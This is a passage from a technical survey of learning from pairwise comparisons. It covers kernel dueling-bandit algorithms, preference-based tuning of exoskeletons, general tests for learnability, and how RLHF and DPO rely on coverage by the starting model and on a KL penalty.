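In the Gaussian-process view, this is the covariance between two utility differences. In the example, the utility difference between options 0.3 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0.94 with the utility difference between options 0.4 and 0.9. A duel between the first pair is therefore nearly as informative about the second pair as a duel between the second pair.

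### Information gain

The information gain γ_T measures how much there is to learn under a given kernel:

$$\gamma_T = \max \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\big(I + K_T/\lambda\big)$$

Here K_T is the table of kernel values for T observations, λ is the noise level or the penalty strength, and the maximum is over all choices of what to observe. For a Gaussian process, this quantity is the most information, as information theory defines it, that T noisy observations can provide about the utility function.

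Suppose λ = 1 and the learner makes T = 1,000,000 observations. If they all concern the same option, the information gain is ½ log(1 + T), or about 7, because later observations add very little. If each concerns a different, unrelated option, the gain is ½T log 2, or about 347,000, because every observation is as informative as the first.

The gain γ_T affects the regret bound through the margins of error, as the number of features did for linear utilities. The margin for each pair shown is β times that pair's standard deviation. The squares of these standard deviations add up to at most a constant times γ_T over the whole run, so the regret bound is of order β√(γ_T T).

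γ_T is of order K log T for K unrelated options and d log T for options with d known features. Apart from logarithms and the factor β, the formula gives √(KT) and √(dT), as before. With infinitely many unrelated options, γ_T is proportional to T, so the bound is linear in T.

Kayal and colleagues list how fast γ_T grows for the two main kernels in d dimensions. It is of order (log T)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel and, up to logarithmic factors, T^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel.

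The size of β decides whether the Matérn rate is good enough. If the learner chooses its duels in the light of earlier results, the usual proofs need a β of order √γ_T, and the regret bound becomes γ_T√T. For a Matérn kernel its exponent is

$$\frac12 + \frac{d}{2\nu+d}$$

which is below 1 only if 2ν > d. If β grows only logarithmically, the bound is √(γ_T T), with exponent (ν + d)/(2ν + d). This is below 1 for every ν and d. At ν = 1 it equals the exponent for a Lipschitz grid.

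The table is for ν = 2.5 and a million duels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (d) | γ_T | γ_T√T | √(γ_T T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(1/6) | 10,000 | 3,160 |
| 2 | T^(2/7) | 51,800 | 7,200 |
| 5 | T^(1/2) | 1,000,000 | 31,600 |
| 10 | T^(2/3) | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

From five dimensions on, the weaker bound is no better than the trivial one.

For the squared-exponential kernel, both bounds are sublinear in any dimension, but powers of a logarithm can be large. In ten dimensions, (log T)^11 is about 3.5 trillion at a million duels. If γ_T grows at this rate, √(γ_T T) falls below T only after about 5 × 10^17 duels, ignoring constants.

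### KernelSelfSparring

Sui and colleagues introduced KernelSelfSparring, an early kernel method for duels, in their paper on multi-dueling. It keeps a Gaussian process over the options. In each round, it draws m random functions from the current process, shows the option that maximises each function, observes the duels between these options and updates the process. The learner explores while the process is uncertain because the draws differ. As the uncertainty shrinks, the same option maximises the different draws, so the learner mostly shows that option several times in a round.

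The process models an option's probability of beating the best option, rather than its utility. The learner doesn't know the best option, so it treats results against whichever options it shows as noisy measurements of that probability. Early wins against weak opponents can make an option look too good. This error shrinks if the opponents improve, but a proof would have to show that they do.

The paper has such a proof only for unrelated options. The proof assumes that if x is better than y, then x does better than y against a third option by at least a fixed fraction of the gap between x and y. Under this assumption, the version without a kernel has regret of order K log T/Δ once T is large enough, where Δ is the gap between the two best options. This bound doesn't cover an infinite set of options. For the kernel version, Sui and colleagues only conjecture a bound that depends on the kernel's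 dimensionality instead of the number of options.

The kernel experiments used two standard test functions, one on an interval with 30 grid points and one on a square with 64. KernelSelfSparring had much lower regret than a version of Sparring that ran a separate Gaussian-process algorithm for each slot, whether there were two options per round or four. On the interval, it also beat BOPPER, which models all pairwise preferences at once.

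One small test without a kernel hid one option of utility 0.8 among 15 of utility 0.2. The learner showed four options per round, so it could try all 16 within four rounds. The test therefore measures how quickly the learner recognises the good option rather than whether it can find it.

### MaxMinLCB

Pásztor and colleagues proved a regret bound for a kernel method that learns directly from the duels, using the logistic link. Their algorithm, MaxMinLCB, treats the choice of each pair as a game between a leader and a follower, who both choose from the options that could still be the best. For each pair, the learner computes a lower confidence bound (the estimate minus a margin of error) on the probability that the first option beats the second. For each possible first option, the follower picks the opponent that makes this bound lowest. The leader anticipates this and picks the first option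 whose lowest bound is highest.

Suppose the learner estimates that A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.55 and A beats C with 0.60, with margins of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.22. The lower bounds are then 0.43, 0.30 and 0.38.

| First option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

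The leader picks A and the follower picks C. B looks better than C on current estimates, but C's record against A is less certain than B's, so C could still be much better than A. Picking A keeps regret low, and comparing it with C tests whether A is really the best option.

With high probability, regret is at most of order γ_T√T at all times T. For Matérn kernels, this bound is sublinear only if 2ν > d, although Pásztor and colleagues describe it as sublinear without this qualification. The bound also grows as the logistic curve flattens. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the inverse of the curve's smallest slope is about 22,000, and according to Kayal and colleagues, the bound contains the square of this number.

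The experiments compared six rules for choosing pairs on seven test functions and one set of Yelp restaurant reviews, with 2,000 duels and 20 runs each. All six used the same confidence bounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The paper says that MaxMinLCB "consistently outperforms" the others, but it has the lowest average regret on four of the eight problems, mostly the harder ones. MultiSBM, which here also uses the kernel, does slightly better on the three smoothest functions, and some of the differences are within the standard error.

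### Learning in batches

Kayal and colleagues reduce the bound to order √(γ_T T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, MR-LPF, divides the duels into a few rounds that mostly get longer. With a million duels, there are five rounds, of about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000 duels.

1. Show the pair of remaining options whose utility difference is most uncertain, and repeat until the round is over.
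2. Fit the utility differences to the results of this round only.
3. Drop every option that is clearly worse than some other remaining option.

The uncertainty in step 1 depends on which pairs the learner has shown, but not on which option won. Within a round, the choice of duels is therefore independent of their results. This independence keeps β from growing like √γ_T, and Saha's staged algorithm for linear utilities relied on the same kind.

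The rounds also remove the problem of the flat logistic curve. If T is large enough, the options left after the first round all beat each other with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. In this range, the slope of the curve is at least 3/16, so its reciprocal is below 6 however widely the original utilities ranged.

The theorem's bound contains the logarithm of the number of options, so a continuum of options again requires a fine grid, which adds a factor of about √(d log T). The theorem also holds only when T exceeds a threshold T₀. With 100 options, a norm bound of 1, a penalty strength of 1 and a failure probability of 1%, the condition in the proof puts T₀ above 100 million duels.

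Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with their own implementation of MaxMinLCB over 60 runs. They used random functions built from squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, the Ackley function (a standard test function with many local peaks), and ratings of 275 restaurants by 20 Yelp users. They placed each restaurant in a 32-dimensional space using a language model's numerical representation of its reviews. MR-LPF had lower average regret on every problem. Its regret stays high during each round and drops sharply at the end of the round, when it discards options, so a user would see many poor options early on.

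Another algorithm, POP-BO (Xu et al., 2024), has a bound of order (γ_T T)^(3/4). For Matérn kernels, this bound is sublinear only if ν exceeds d.

### Is √(γ_T T) the best possible rate?

For a Matérn kernel, the result of Kayal and colleagues implies that a learner can find an option within ε of the best after order ε^(−(2+d/ν)) duels, up to logarithmic factors. Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that a learner who receives numerical scores needs at least that many scores. Learning from duels would then take no more observations than learning from scores, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

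Kayal and colleagues call this match informal. The lower bound assumes normal noise in the scores, while the logistic link corresponds to Gumbel noise. This mismatch doesn't arise for the normal link in the three-setting example, because comparing two scores with normal noise produces exactly that link. The lower bound of Scarlett and colleagues therefore holds for duels with a normal link, by the reduction from scores to duels. The upper bound of Kayal and colleagues is for the logistic link, so the formal argument still has a gap, though the growth rates probably match.

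### Tuning an exoskeleton

A robotic exoskeleton moves or supports its wearer's legs. People differ in which gait feels comfortable. Each duel requires the wearer to walk with two settings, so the number of duels is in the tens.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) adapted Sui and colleagues' method to this problem. Their algorithm, CoSpar, puts the Gaussian process on the wearer's utility and uses the normal link. The wearer can also compare a gait with earlier ones they remember, or suggest a change such as a longer step. The algorithm treats each suggestion as another preference and can give it less weight.

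Simulations tested CoSpar on 100 random utility functions over a grid of 900 options. With 150 trials, it could try at most a sixth of the grid, but it still approached the best option. Suggestions helped in every configuration. The functions came from a Gaussian process, so CoSpar, which is based on one, was well suited to them.

In one trial, three people each tried 20 gaits that differed in step length. The algorithm selected similar but distinct step lengths for them. To validate the results, each person then ranked three gaits without knowing which one the algorithm had selected. The trial shows that the method can work, but with three people and one parameter it is too small to measure how well.

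More parameters make the search harder and the calculations slower. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) handle this by searching along one line through the parameter space at a time. They report that the method needed few samples in simulations and human trials.

In a later trial, *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton, namely the timing and size of the torque at three points of the walking cycle. Five healthy participants walked on a treadmill at three speeds. They made 20 comparisons in each run, and the whole session took about 21 minutes.

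The participants then compared the tuned torque profile with random ones, without being told that this phase had begun. They chose the tuned profile 90.7% of the time. The paper lists two validation comparisons per run in one place and five in another. The reported percentages are consistent with five, which would mean participants chose the tuned profile in 136 of 150 comparisons.

Random profiles are easy to beat, however. A learner without a kernel could draw ten random profiles and pick the best in a knockout tournament of nine comparisons. Without noise, the winner would beat a new random profile with probability 10/11, or 91%. Real choices are noisy, so such a learner would probably score lower. Still, the validation shows that the tuned profiles were better than most, but not how close they were to the best or how much the kernel contributed.

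Liu and colleagues also report that metabolic rate fell by about 15% compared with walking unassisted. The comparison didn't include an untuned profile, so this figure measures the combined benefit of the assistance and its tuning.

Their paper gives a regret bound of order √(γ_T T), with a further factor for the width of the confidence bounds. This bound can't explain the result of the trial. For a squared-exponential kernel in six dimensions, γ_T grows like (log T)^7, which is about 2,200 after 20 comparisons. Ignoring constants, √(γ_T T) is then about 208, ten times the number of comparisons. If 20 comparisons are enough, it is because the wearers' utilities are much simpler than the worst case or because many profiles are good.

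### What a wrong kernel costs

Pásztor and colleagues also tested algorithms with wrong assumptions, using feedback on single options rather than duels. On the Ackley function, an algorithm that assumed a linear utility had regret that grew linearly. One that treated all options as unrelated improved, but more slowly than the kernel methods. Ignoring similarity was workable because the set had only 100 options.

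A kernel of the right type can still have the wrong length scale. Take the earlier bell-shaped utility e^(−50(x − 0.7)²), whose width is w = 0.1. Under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, its squared norm is

$$\frac{w^2}{\ell\sqrt{2w^2 - \ell^2}}$$

as long as ℓ is below √2·w, or about 0.141. At longer length scales, the norm is infinite.

| Assumed length scale | Norm of the utility |
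|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.14 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | infinite |

If the length scale is too short, the guarantee still holds, but learning is slower. At ℓ = 0.01, settings 0.03 apart are practically unrelated, so the learner has to try many more of them. In ten dimensions, halving the length scale multiplies the number of practically unrelated regions by about 1,000.

If the length scale is too long, no norm bound is valid and the theorems no longer apply. The learner may become overconfident about settings it hasn't tried and discard the best one. It may still work, because functions with a finite norm can come close to the true utility, but the theory doesn't limit how much it can lose. Setting the norm bound B too low carries the same risk, because both MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF use B to calculate their margins of error.

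The length scale also depends on the parameters' units. Liu and colleagues fix their kernel in advance, with a main term of e^(−0.1r²) for two torque profiles at distance r. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, this term is 0.55 even for the two most different profiles, so the learner gets some information about every profile from each comparison. If timing is measured in percent of the walking cycle, the term is below 0.0001 for two profiles whose torque peaks are ten percentage points apart, and the learner treats them as unrelated.

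## Is there a general test for enough structure?

Each assumption so far came with its own proof. A general test would determine, for any class of utility functions (the functions the learner considers possible), whether one learner can guarantee sublinear regret on the whole class. Classification, the problem of learning to sort examples into two groups, has such a test, based on a number called the VC dimension. For bandits, Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, describe the literature as "a fractured menagerie of special cases". Researchers have proposed several candidates for a general test, and one works for duels.

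### Eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of options in which no option's value can be worked out from the values of the options before it.

More precisely, an option x is ε-independent of earlier options x₁, …, x_n if the class contains two utility functions u and v with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u(x_i)-v(x_i)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad |u(x)-v(x)| > \varepsilon$$

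An option x is independent of the options the learner has already tried if two candidate functions nearly agree on all of those options but disagree on x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is independent of those before it, at a single scale of at least ε.

For K unrelated options, the dimension is K, because the first K − 1 values don't determine the last one, and the value of a repeated option is already known. For utilities that are weighted sums of d known features, the run stops after d options if the learner knows the values exactly, because every further feature vector is a combination of the earlier ones. With a tolerance of ε, small errors can add up, and the dimension is of order d log(1/ε).

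Russo and Van Roy's regret bound is of order √(E·N·T), up to logarithms, where E is the eluder dimension and N is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. With d features, E and N are both about d, which gives the familiar d√T. With K unrelated options, both are about K, which gives K√T, too high by a factor of √K.

To apply this to duels, we treat each pair of options as a single decision whose value is the probability that the first option beats the second. With arbitrary preferences among 1,000 options, the dimension is then 499,500, the number of pairs. Yet Saha and Gaillard's bound of order √(KT) holds for those preferences too, so most of the possible surprises don't matter for regret.

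A finite eluder dimension is therefore helpful but not necessary. In an example from Hanneke and Yang, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the utility is 1 everywhere except at finitely many points, where it is 0. Any untried point could be one of the exceptions, so the eluder dimension is infinite. But a single random draw is optimal with probability one.

### A single ReLU unit

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a basic building block of neural networks. It outputs max(0, z), so it is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. One such unit is enough to bring back the hidden-option case. Let the options be all vectors x of length 1 in d dimensions, and let

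$$u(x) = 2\Delta\,\max\!\big(0,\; v\cdot x - \tfrac12\big)$$

for some unknown direction v, also of length 1. The utility is Δ at x = v and falls to 0 at an angle of 60°. The learner may know everything except v.

In the section on known features, we saw that d dimensions contain at least about e^(d/32) directions whose pairwise cosines are at most 1/2. If v is one of these directions, all the others have utility 0. After trying some of them and finding only utility 0, any of the rest could still be v, so the eluder dimension is at least about e^(d/32). For d = 1,000, that is about 37 trillion.

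A large eluder dimension doesn't prove that learning is slow, but the counting argument from the second section does. If v is drawn uniformly at random, any given option lies within 60° of it with probability at most e^(−d/8). Until the learner shows such an option, every duel is a fair coin flip. Under the linear link,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\ge\; \Delta T\big(1 - 2Te^{-d/8}\big)$$

With 200 dimensions and a million duels, the learner loses more than 99.99% of the maximum. If the utility were v·x, with the same 200 unknown numbers, the regret bound would be of order d√T. Counting parameters therefore can't serve as a test. The kink removes the slope, which in the linear case gives the learner information wherever it compares options.

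For any fixed d, these utilities are Lipschitz, so a grid still guarantees sublinear regret eventually, but in 200 dimensions that takes far more duels than anyone could realistically run.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The eluder dimension counts every possible surprise, including those that have no bearing on which option is best. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin (2021) proposed a quantity that sets regret directly against information, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). For numerical rewards it is

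$$\mathrm{dec}_c(\bar u) = \inf_{p}\,\sup_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max u - u(x) - c\,D^2\big(u(x),\bar u(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here ū is a reference utility that represents the learner's current estimate, and p is a distribution over options. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how easily a sample distinguishes two reward distributions. The number c is the weight placed on information, written as γ in the literature.

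We can read the formula as a game. The learner chooses how often to show each option, and an opponent then chooses the true utility u. The learner's loss is its expected shortfall minus c for each unit of evidence that its estimate is wrong. If the value of the game is small, the learner can ensure that, whatever u is, it either does well or learns something.

For K unrelated options with rewards of 0 or 1, take a reference under which every option pays 1 with probability 1/2. The opponent can raise one option's probability by Δ, which changes D² from 0 to about Δ² at that option and nowhere else. Whatever p is, some option has probability at most 1/K, and if the opponent picks it, the value is at least about

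$$\Delta\Big(1-\frac1K\Big) - \frac{c\,\Delta^2}{K}$$

The opponent does best by choosing Δ ≈ K/(2c), which gives a value of K/(4c). Foster and colleagues show that no reference makes the value larger than order K/c. A learner stays within this bound by showing each option with a probability that falls as its estimated gap grows.

If the set is infinite, the opponent can choose an option whose probability is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. The refund then disappears, and the value doesn't fall no matter how large c is.

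Hanneke and Yang give a simplified form of the resulting regret bounds. The lower bound is the largest value of min{dec_c·T, c} over all c, and the upper bound is the smallest value of max{dec_c·T, c·est} over all c. The term est measures how hard it is to estimate the true model and depends on how many models are needed to approximate the class. For K unrelated options, the lower bound has the correct order, √(KT), and the upper bound is larger by a factor of √est.

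The two bounds together determine whether a class is learnable only under two conditions. One is that finitely many models can approximate the whole class at every level of precision, so that est grows more slowly than T. The class with finitely many bad points fails this condition. Its functions are too far apart for finitely many models to approximate them all, so the upper bound is infinite, even though the class is trivial to learn.

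The other condition concerns the reference. The upper bound allows mixtures of models as references, while the original lower bound allowed only members of the class. Suppose the class contains only hidden-option utilities on an infinite set. If the reference is one of them, the learner can show that reference's good option and immediately expose any difference from the truth. Hanneke and Yang calculate that the lower bound is then below 1, although the real regret grows in proportion to T. A mixture over very many positions of the good option gives almost no value to any option, so it doesn't help the learner choose what to show. Foster, Golowich and Han extended the lower bound to allow mixtures in 2023, and their version does imply that the hidden-option case is unlearnable. When both conditions hold, the simplified bounds imply that sublinear regret is possible exactly when the coefficient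 tends to zero as c grows.

For duels, p becomes a distribution over pairs, the shortfall becomes the regret of the pair, and D² compares the odds of the duel under the two utilities. In the hidden-option case with the linear link, the evidence from a duel that includes the good option is about Δ²/4. Each duel has two places, so some option appears in at most 2/K of the duels. The value is then at least about Δ(1 − 1/K) − cΔ²/(2K), which the opponent can raise to K/(2c). This grows at the same rate as for rewards, which fits the earlier finding that duels over a finite set are not much harder.

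### A lower bound for one particular utility

The quantities so far describe the worst utility in a class. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, ask instead how much exploration a particular utility requires. They consider learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. For such a learner, regret is at least C ln T for large T, where C depends on the true utility θ and is the solution of an optimisation problem:

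$$\min_{\eta\ge 0}\;\sum_x \eta(x)\,\mathrm{gap}(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x \eta(x)\,D(\theta,\lambda,x)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every confusing } \lambda$$

The learner tries option x about η(x) ln T times. A utility λ is confusing if a different option is best under it, but the truly best option gives the same results under λ as under θ. A learner that shows only the best option could therefore never rule λ out. The constraint requires enough trials of other options to rule out each confusing λ, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the information per trial. The more structure the class has, the fewer confusing utilities remain.

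If the options are in a row and utility is known to have a single peak, the learner only has to rule out the best option's two neighbours. These are the hardest options to rule out, which limits the saving. Suppose 1,001 settings have average rewards that peak at 0.6 in the middle and fall by 0.0005 at each step away from it. Without structure, C is about 13,600. Knowing that there is a single peak removes 998 of the 1,000 other settings from the sum, but only reduces C to about 2,000, or one seventh of its original value.

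For Lipschitz utilities with 0-or-1 rewards, the problem reduces to a linear program with one variable per option. For linear utilities, the constraints require accurate estimates of the differences between the best option and the others. An option that the learner already knows to be bad may be the most efficient source of that information. Optimistic algorithms such as UCB stop showing options that are clearly bad, and so does Thompson sampling, which acts on random draws from the learner's current beliefs. Combes and colleagues note that this is why neither approach can reach the bound in general.

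Combes and colleagues handle duels by treating each pair as one arm, with a regret that the learner doesn't observe. If the only assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists, the learner must show that each other option loses to at least one opponent, and the best opponent to use is the one with the lowest regret per unit of information. For the options A, B and C from the first section, with utilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the linear link, ruling out C through duels with A adds about 1.1 ln T to the regret, while duels with B would add 7.3 ln T. Ruling out B adds another 2.4 ln T, so the total is about 3.5 ln T, or 49 for a million duels.

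Combes and colleagues' algorithm, OSSB, solves the optimisation problem for its current estimates in every round and explores whichever option is furthest behind its target. It also occasionally tries neglected options to keep the estimates accurate. In simulations with 81 options and three features, it had the lowest average regret of the algorithms tested. But the problem can have infinitely many constraints, and Van Parys and Golrezaei (2020) say in *Optimal Learning for Structured Bandits* that solving it in every round is computationally prohibitive except in a few cases. For structures that can be written as convex constraints on the reward distributions, their algorithm solves an equivalent finite problem, and does so only about log T times.

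The theory also assumes a finite set of options with a unique best one, and it holds only in the limit of large T. In the hidden-option case with Δ = 0.4, a few duels between the good option and any worthless one are enough to rule out all alternatives, so C is about 2.4 however many options there are. After 10,000 duels, C ln T is about 22, while the counting bound for a million options was 3,920. The gap arises because C ln T includes only what it takes to confirm the best option. What it takes to find that option becomes negligible as T grows while K stays fixed.

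### A test that works for duels

The quantity that settles the question is a guaranteed level of coverage. For a shortfall α, it is

$$V(\alpha) = \sup_{p}\,\inf_{u}\;P_{x\sim p}\big(\max u - u(x) \le \alpha\big)$$

The learner chooses one sampling distribution p before it knows anything about the true utility. V(α) is the highest probability it can guarantee, whichever utility in the class is the true one, that an option drawn from p is within α of the best option. Hanneke and Yang used a version for utilities that are always 0 or 1. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, call the general form the generalized maximin volume and credit it to their 2025 work. For noisy numerical rewards, a class has a learner with a uniform sublinear bound if and only if V(α) is positive for every α > 0.

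| Class of utilities | V(α) |
|---|---|
| K unrelated options | at least 1/K |
| Hidden option in an infinite set | 0 for α < Δ |
| Lipschitz with L = 1 on a d-dimensional cube | at least about (2α)^d |
| Concave in d dimensions, with a range of at most 1 | at least α^d |
| Value 1 except at finitely many points of an interval | 1 |

Neither paper treats duels, but the criterion carries over. If V(α) is positive, the learner can draw about ln(T)/V(α) options from a suitable p and run a finite-set algorithm on them, as it did earlier to find an option in the top share q. The algorithm of Saha and Gaillard then gives, under the linear link,

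$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; \alpha T + 8\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{V(\alpha)}} + 3$$

apart from rounding. As T grows, the average loss falls to α, and the learner can let α shrink slowly as the horizon grows.

We can prove the converse by adapting a proof by Hanneke and Wang. Suppose some duel learner guarantees an average regret of at most α/2 after T₀ duels, whatever the utility.

1. Run the learner for T₀ rounds, but give it fair coin flips instead of the results of duels. Then pick one of the 2T₀ places in those duels at random and take the option shown there. This defines a sampling distribution that doesn't depend on the utility.
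2. With real duels, the average shortfall of the options shown would be at most α/2. An option picked at random from them would therefore be within α of the best with probability at least 1/2.
3. Each duel has only two possible results, so the coin flips match the real results in all T₀ rounds with probability 2^(−T₀). In that case, the learner shows exactly the same options.

So the distribution from step 1 draws an option within α of the best with probability at least 2^(−T₀−1). This bound is tiny, about 4 × 10^(−31) for T₀ = 100, but it is positive and the same for every utility. The argument works with other links if a small preference gap implies a small utility shortfall.

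Because of this exponential loss, V(α) determines whether learning is possible but not how long it takes. With 200 dimensions and Δ = 1, the linear utility v·x and the ReLU utility above both have V(1/2) below 2 × 10^(−11). The linear class has regret of order d√T, but every learner fails on the ReLU class for millions of duels. V(α) does not reflect this difference because it measures only what sampling can achieve, and sampling is a poor way to learn a linear function.

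The test becomes stricter if the utility can change from round to round. Hanneke and Wang prove that V(α) must then be positive for all averages of functions in the class, not only for the functions themselves. Their example is the class of functions that equal 1 on any set covering half of an interval and 0 on the rest. If the utility is fixed, a random draw is optimal half the time. But an adversary can switch at random between two functions that are opposites everywhere except at one point, where both equal 1. Every other point is then worth 1/2 on average, which makes the point worth 1 a hidden option.

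*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that no combinatorial dimension can characterise bandit learnability. In the standard definition it uses, finitely many options and functions must be enough to show that the dimension is large. Suppose we add one known option that is always best to an unlearnable hidden-option class. Learning becomes trivial, but every finite pattern that made the original class look hard is still there. V(α) is not a dimension of this kind, as the VC dimension is. It depends on the whole set of options, so it changes when the new option is added.

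### When the axioms do not settle the question

Without noise, one obstacle to a general test is that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not always settle whether a learner exists. Hanneke and Yang construct a class of utility functions for which neither answer can be proved from these axioms. Logicians call such a question independent of the axioms. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) distinguishes this from the other sense of "undecidable", in which no computer program can answer every case of a question.

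Their proof starts from a different learning problem, which Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2019. An unknown distribution P puts all its probability on countably many points of an interval. The learner sees a random sample and must name a finite set of points that captures nearly all of the probability. To succeed, it has to guess points it has never seen. Whether any method can do this depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the interval, and the ZFC axioms don't determine that number.

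Hanneke and Yang turn this into a bandit problem with two kinds of options. Each finite set h has an option with reward (2 + P(h))/3, so a good option is one whose set contains most of the probability. The rest are data options, whose rewards are never more than 1/3. Some data options have rewards that are points from P, written as exact real numbers, and others have rewards that indicate how many of those options to sample from. By trying data options at random, a learner obtains a sample from P. The difficult half of the proof shows that the learner gets no decisive extra help from the finite-set options. The bandit problem is therefore learnable exactly when the original one is, and the same holds for sublinear regret.

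Hanneke and Yang concluded that a complete, explicit and simple characterisation probably couldn't exist, and they recommended looking for tests that cover particular families of problems. V(α) is simple and complete for noisy rewards, but it doesn't contradict their theorem, because their construction relies on rewards that the learner observes exactly. A single such reward is a real number, which can encode a point of the interval with infinite precision. If the same option gives a reward of only 0 or 1, with the same average, each trial yields one binary digit, and no fixed number of trials can identify an arbitrary point.

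We can apply V(α) to the noisy version of their class. Suppose P puts all its probability on one unknown point. A near-optimal option must be a finite set that contains this point. Under any sampling distribution over finite sets, only countably many points have a positive chance of being included, so some point in the uncountable interval has no chance. V(α) is therefore zero for small α, and ZFC proves that the noisy class is unlearnable. The same is true if the learner observes duels between these options, since a duel also gives only one bit.

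## What structure do language models rely on when they learn from preferences?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of text, then often adjust it with comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each comparison is a duel, and the options are the possible answers to the prompt.

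With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible answers. This set is finite, so the bound of 8√(KT) applies, but it is smaller than the trivial bound only after about 10^472 duels. In the hidden-option case, a learner with a million duels would show the good answer with probability at most 2 × 10^(−464).

Real training needs far less data than this. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite leading open-source chatbots trained on fewer than 100,000 samples. So few samples can be enough because a network applies what it learns from one text to others, the starting model already writes some good answers, and training penalises moving far from that model.

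### Sharing between texts

In the classical method, a network called the reward model estimates the utility of any answer to any prompt. Developers fit this network to the results of duels, usually with the logistic link, and then train the language model to write answers with high estimated utility. As in the model with known features, all estimates share the same weights, so each duel also changes the estimates for untried answers.

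The theory usually assumes that the true utility function is one of N candidates, so its bounds contain log N instead of the number of answers. But a small log N doesn't make learning easy. The hidden-option case with 10^470 answers has 10^470 candidates, so log N is only about 1,082, yet no learner can find the good answer in a realistic number of duels. Many theorems therefore also require a small eluder dimension or something similar, and in high dimensions even a single ReLU unit can fail that requirement.

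### Coverage by the starting model

Coverage is the probability that the starting model gives to good answers. If it is high enough, the learner can find good answers by sampling, as it can in an infinite set where good options are common. If good answers have a total probability of 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. If their total probability is 10^(−50), a billion duels with two draws each have a probability of 2 × 10^(−41) of including one. For a learner that only samples from the starting model, this is practically the same as the hidden-option case.

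The total probability of all the wordings of a good answer matters because any particular wording is extremely unlikely. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.32, the whole text has a probability of about 10^(−50). The model can still produce a good answer often if there are enough ways to word it.

Sampling alone would also be wasteful, because a learner that treated every prompt separately might need thousands of samples for each. Shared weights let the learner use duels from other prompts.

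Coverage ultimately comes from the text used in the first stage of training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that a model is unlikely to cover good answers to a task if its training text does not. It also says that researchers believe common methods need coverage, but understand the reasons less well.

### The penalty and its solution

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) for the probability under the new model. For a given prompt, training aims to maximise

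$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and many papers write it as 1/η. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

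We can check this by rewriting the objective as J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only if π = π\*.

Suppose the good answers have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. The table shows the total probability of good answers under π\*.

| β | e^(1/β) | Good answers start at 1 in 1,000 | Good answers start at 10^(−50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 3 × 10^(−50) |
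| 0.1 | 22,000 | 95.7% | 2 × 10^(−46) |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | almost 100% | 3 × 10^(−7) |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10^86 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.1, the target π\* makes the first kind of good answer the usual one and almost completely ignores the second.

With this penalty, regret is the shortfall in J compared with π\*. If the starting model gives good answers with probability 10^(−50) and β = 0.1, a learner that never changes that model has a regret of about 2 × 10^(−47) per round. Measured against the best answer, it loses almost the full utility of 1 each round. The penalty makes the hidden-option case easy because the learner no longer has to find the hidden option.

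The solution also makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Rearranging it gives

$$u(y) - u(y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_0(y')}$$

so a language model's probabilities imply a utility difference between any two answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits these differences to the results of duels.

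### Logarithmic regret

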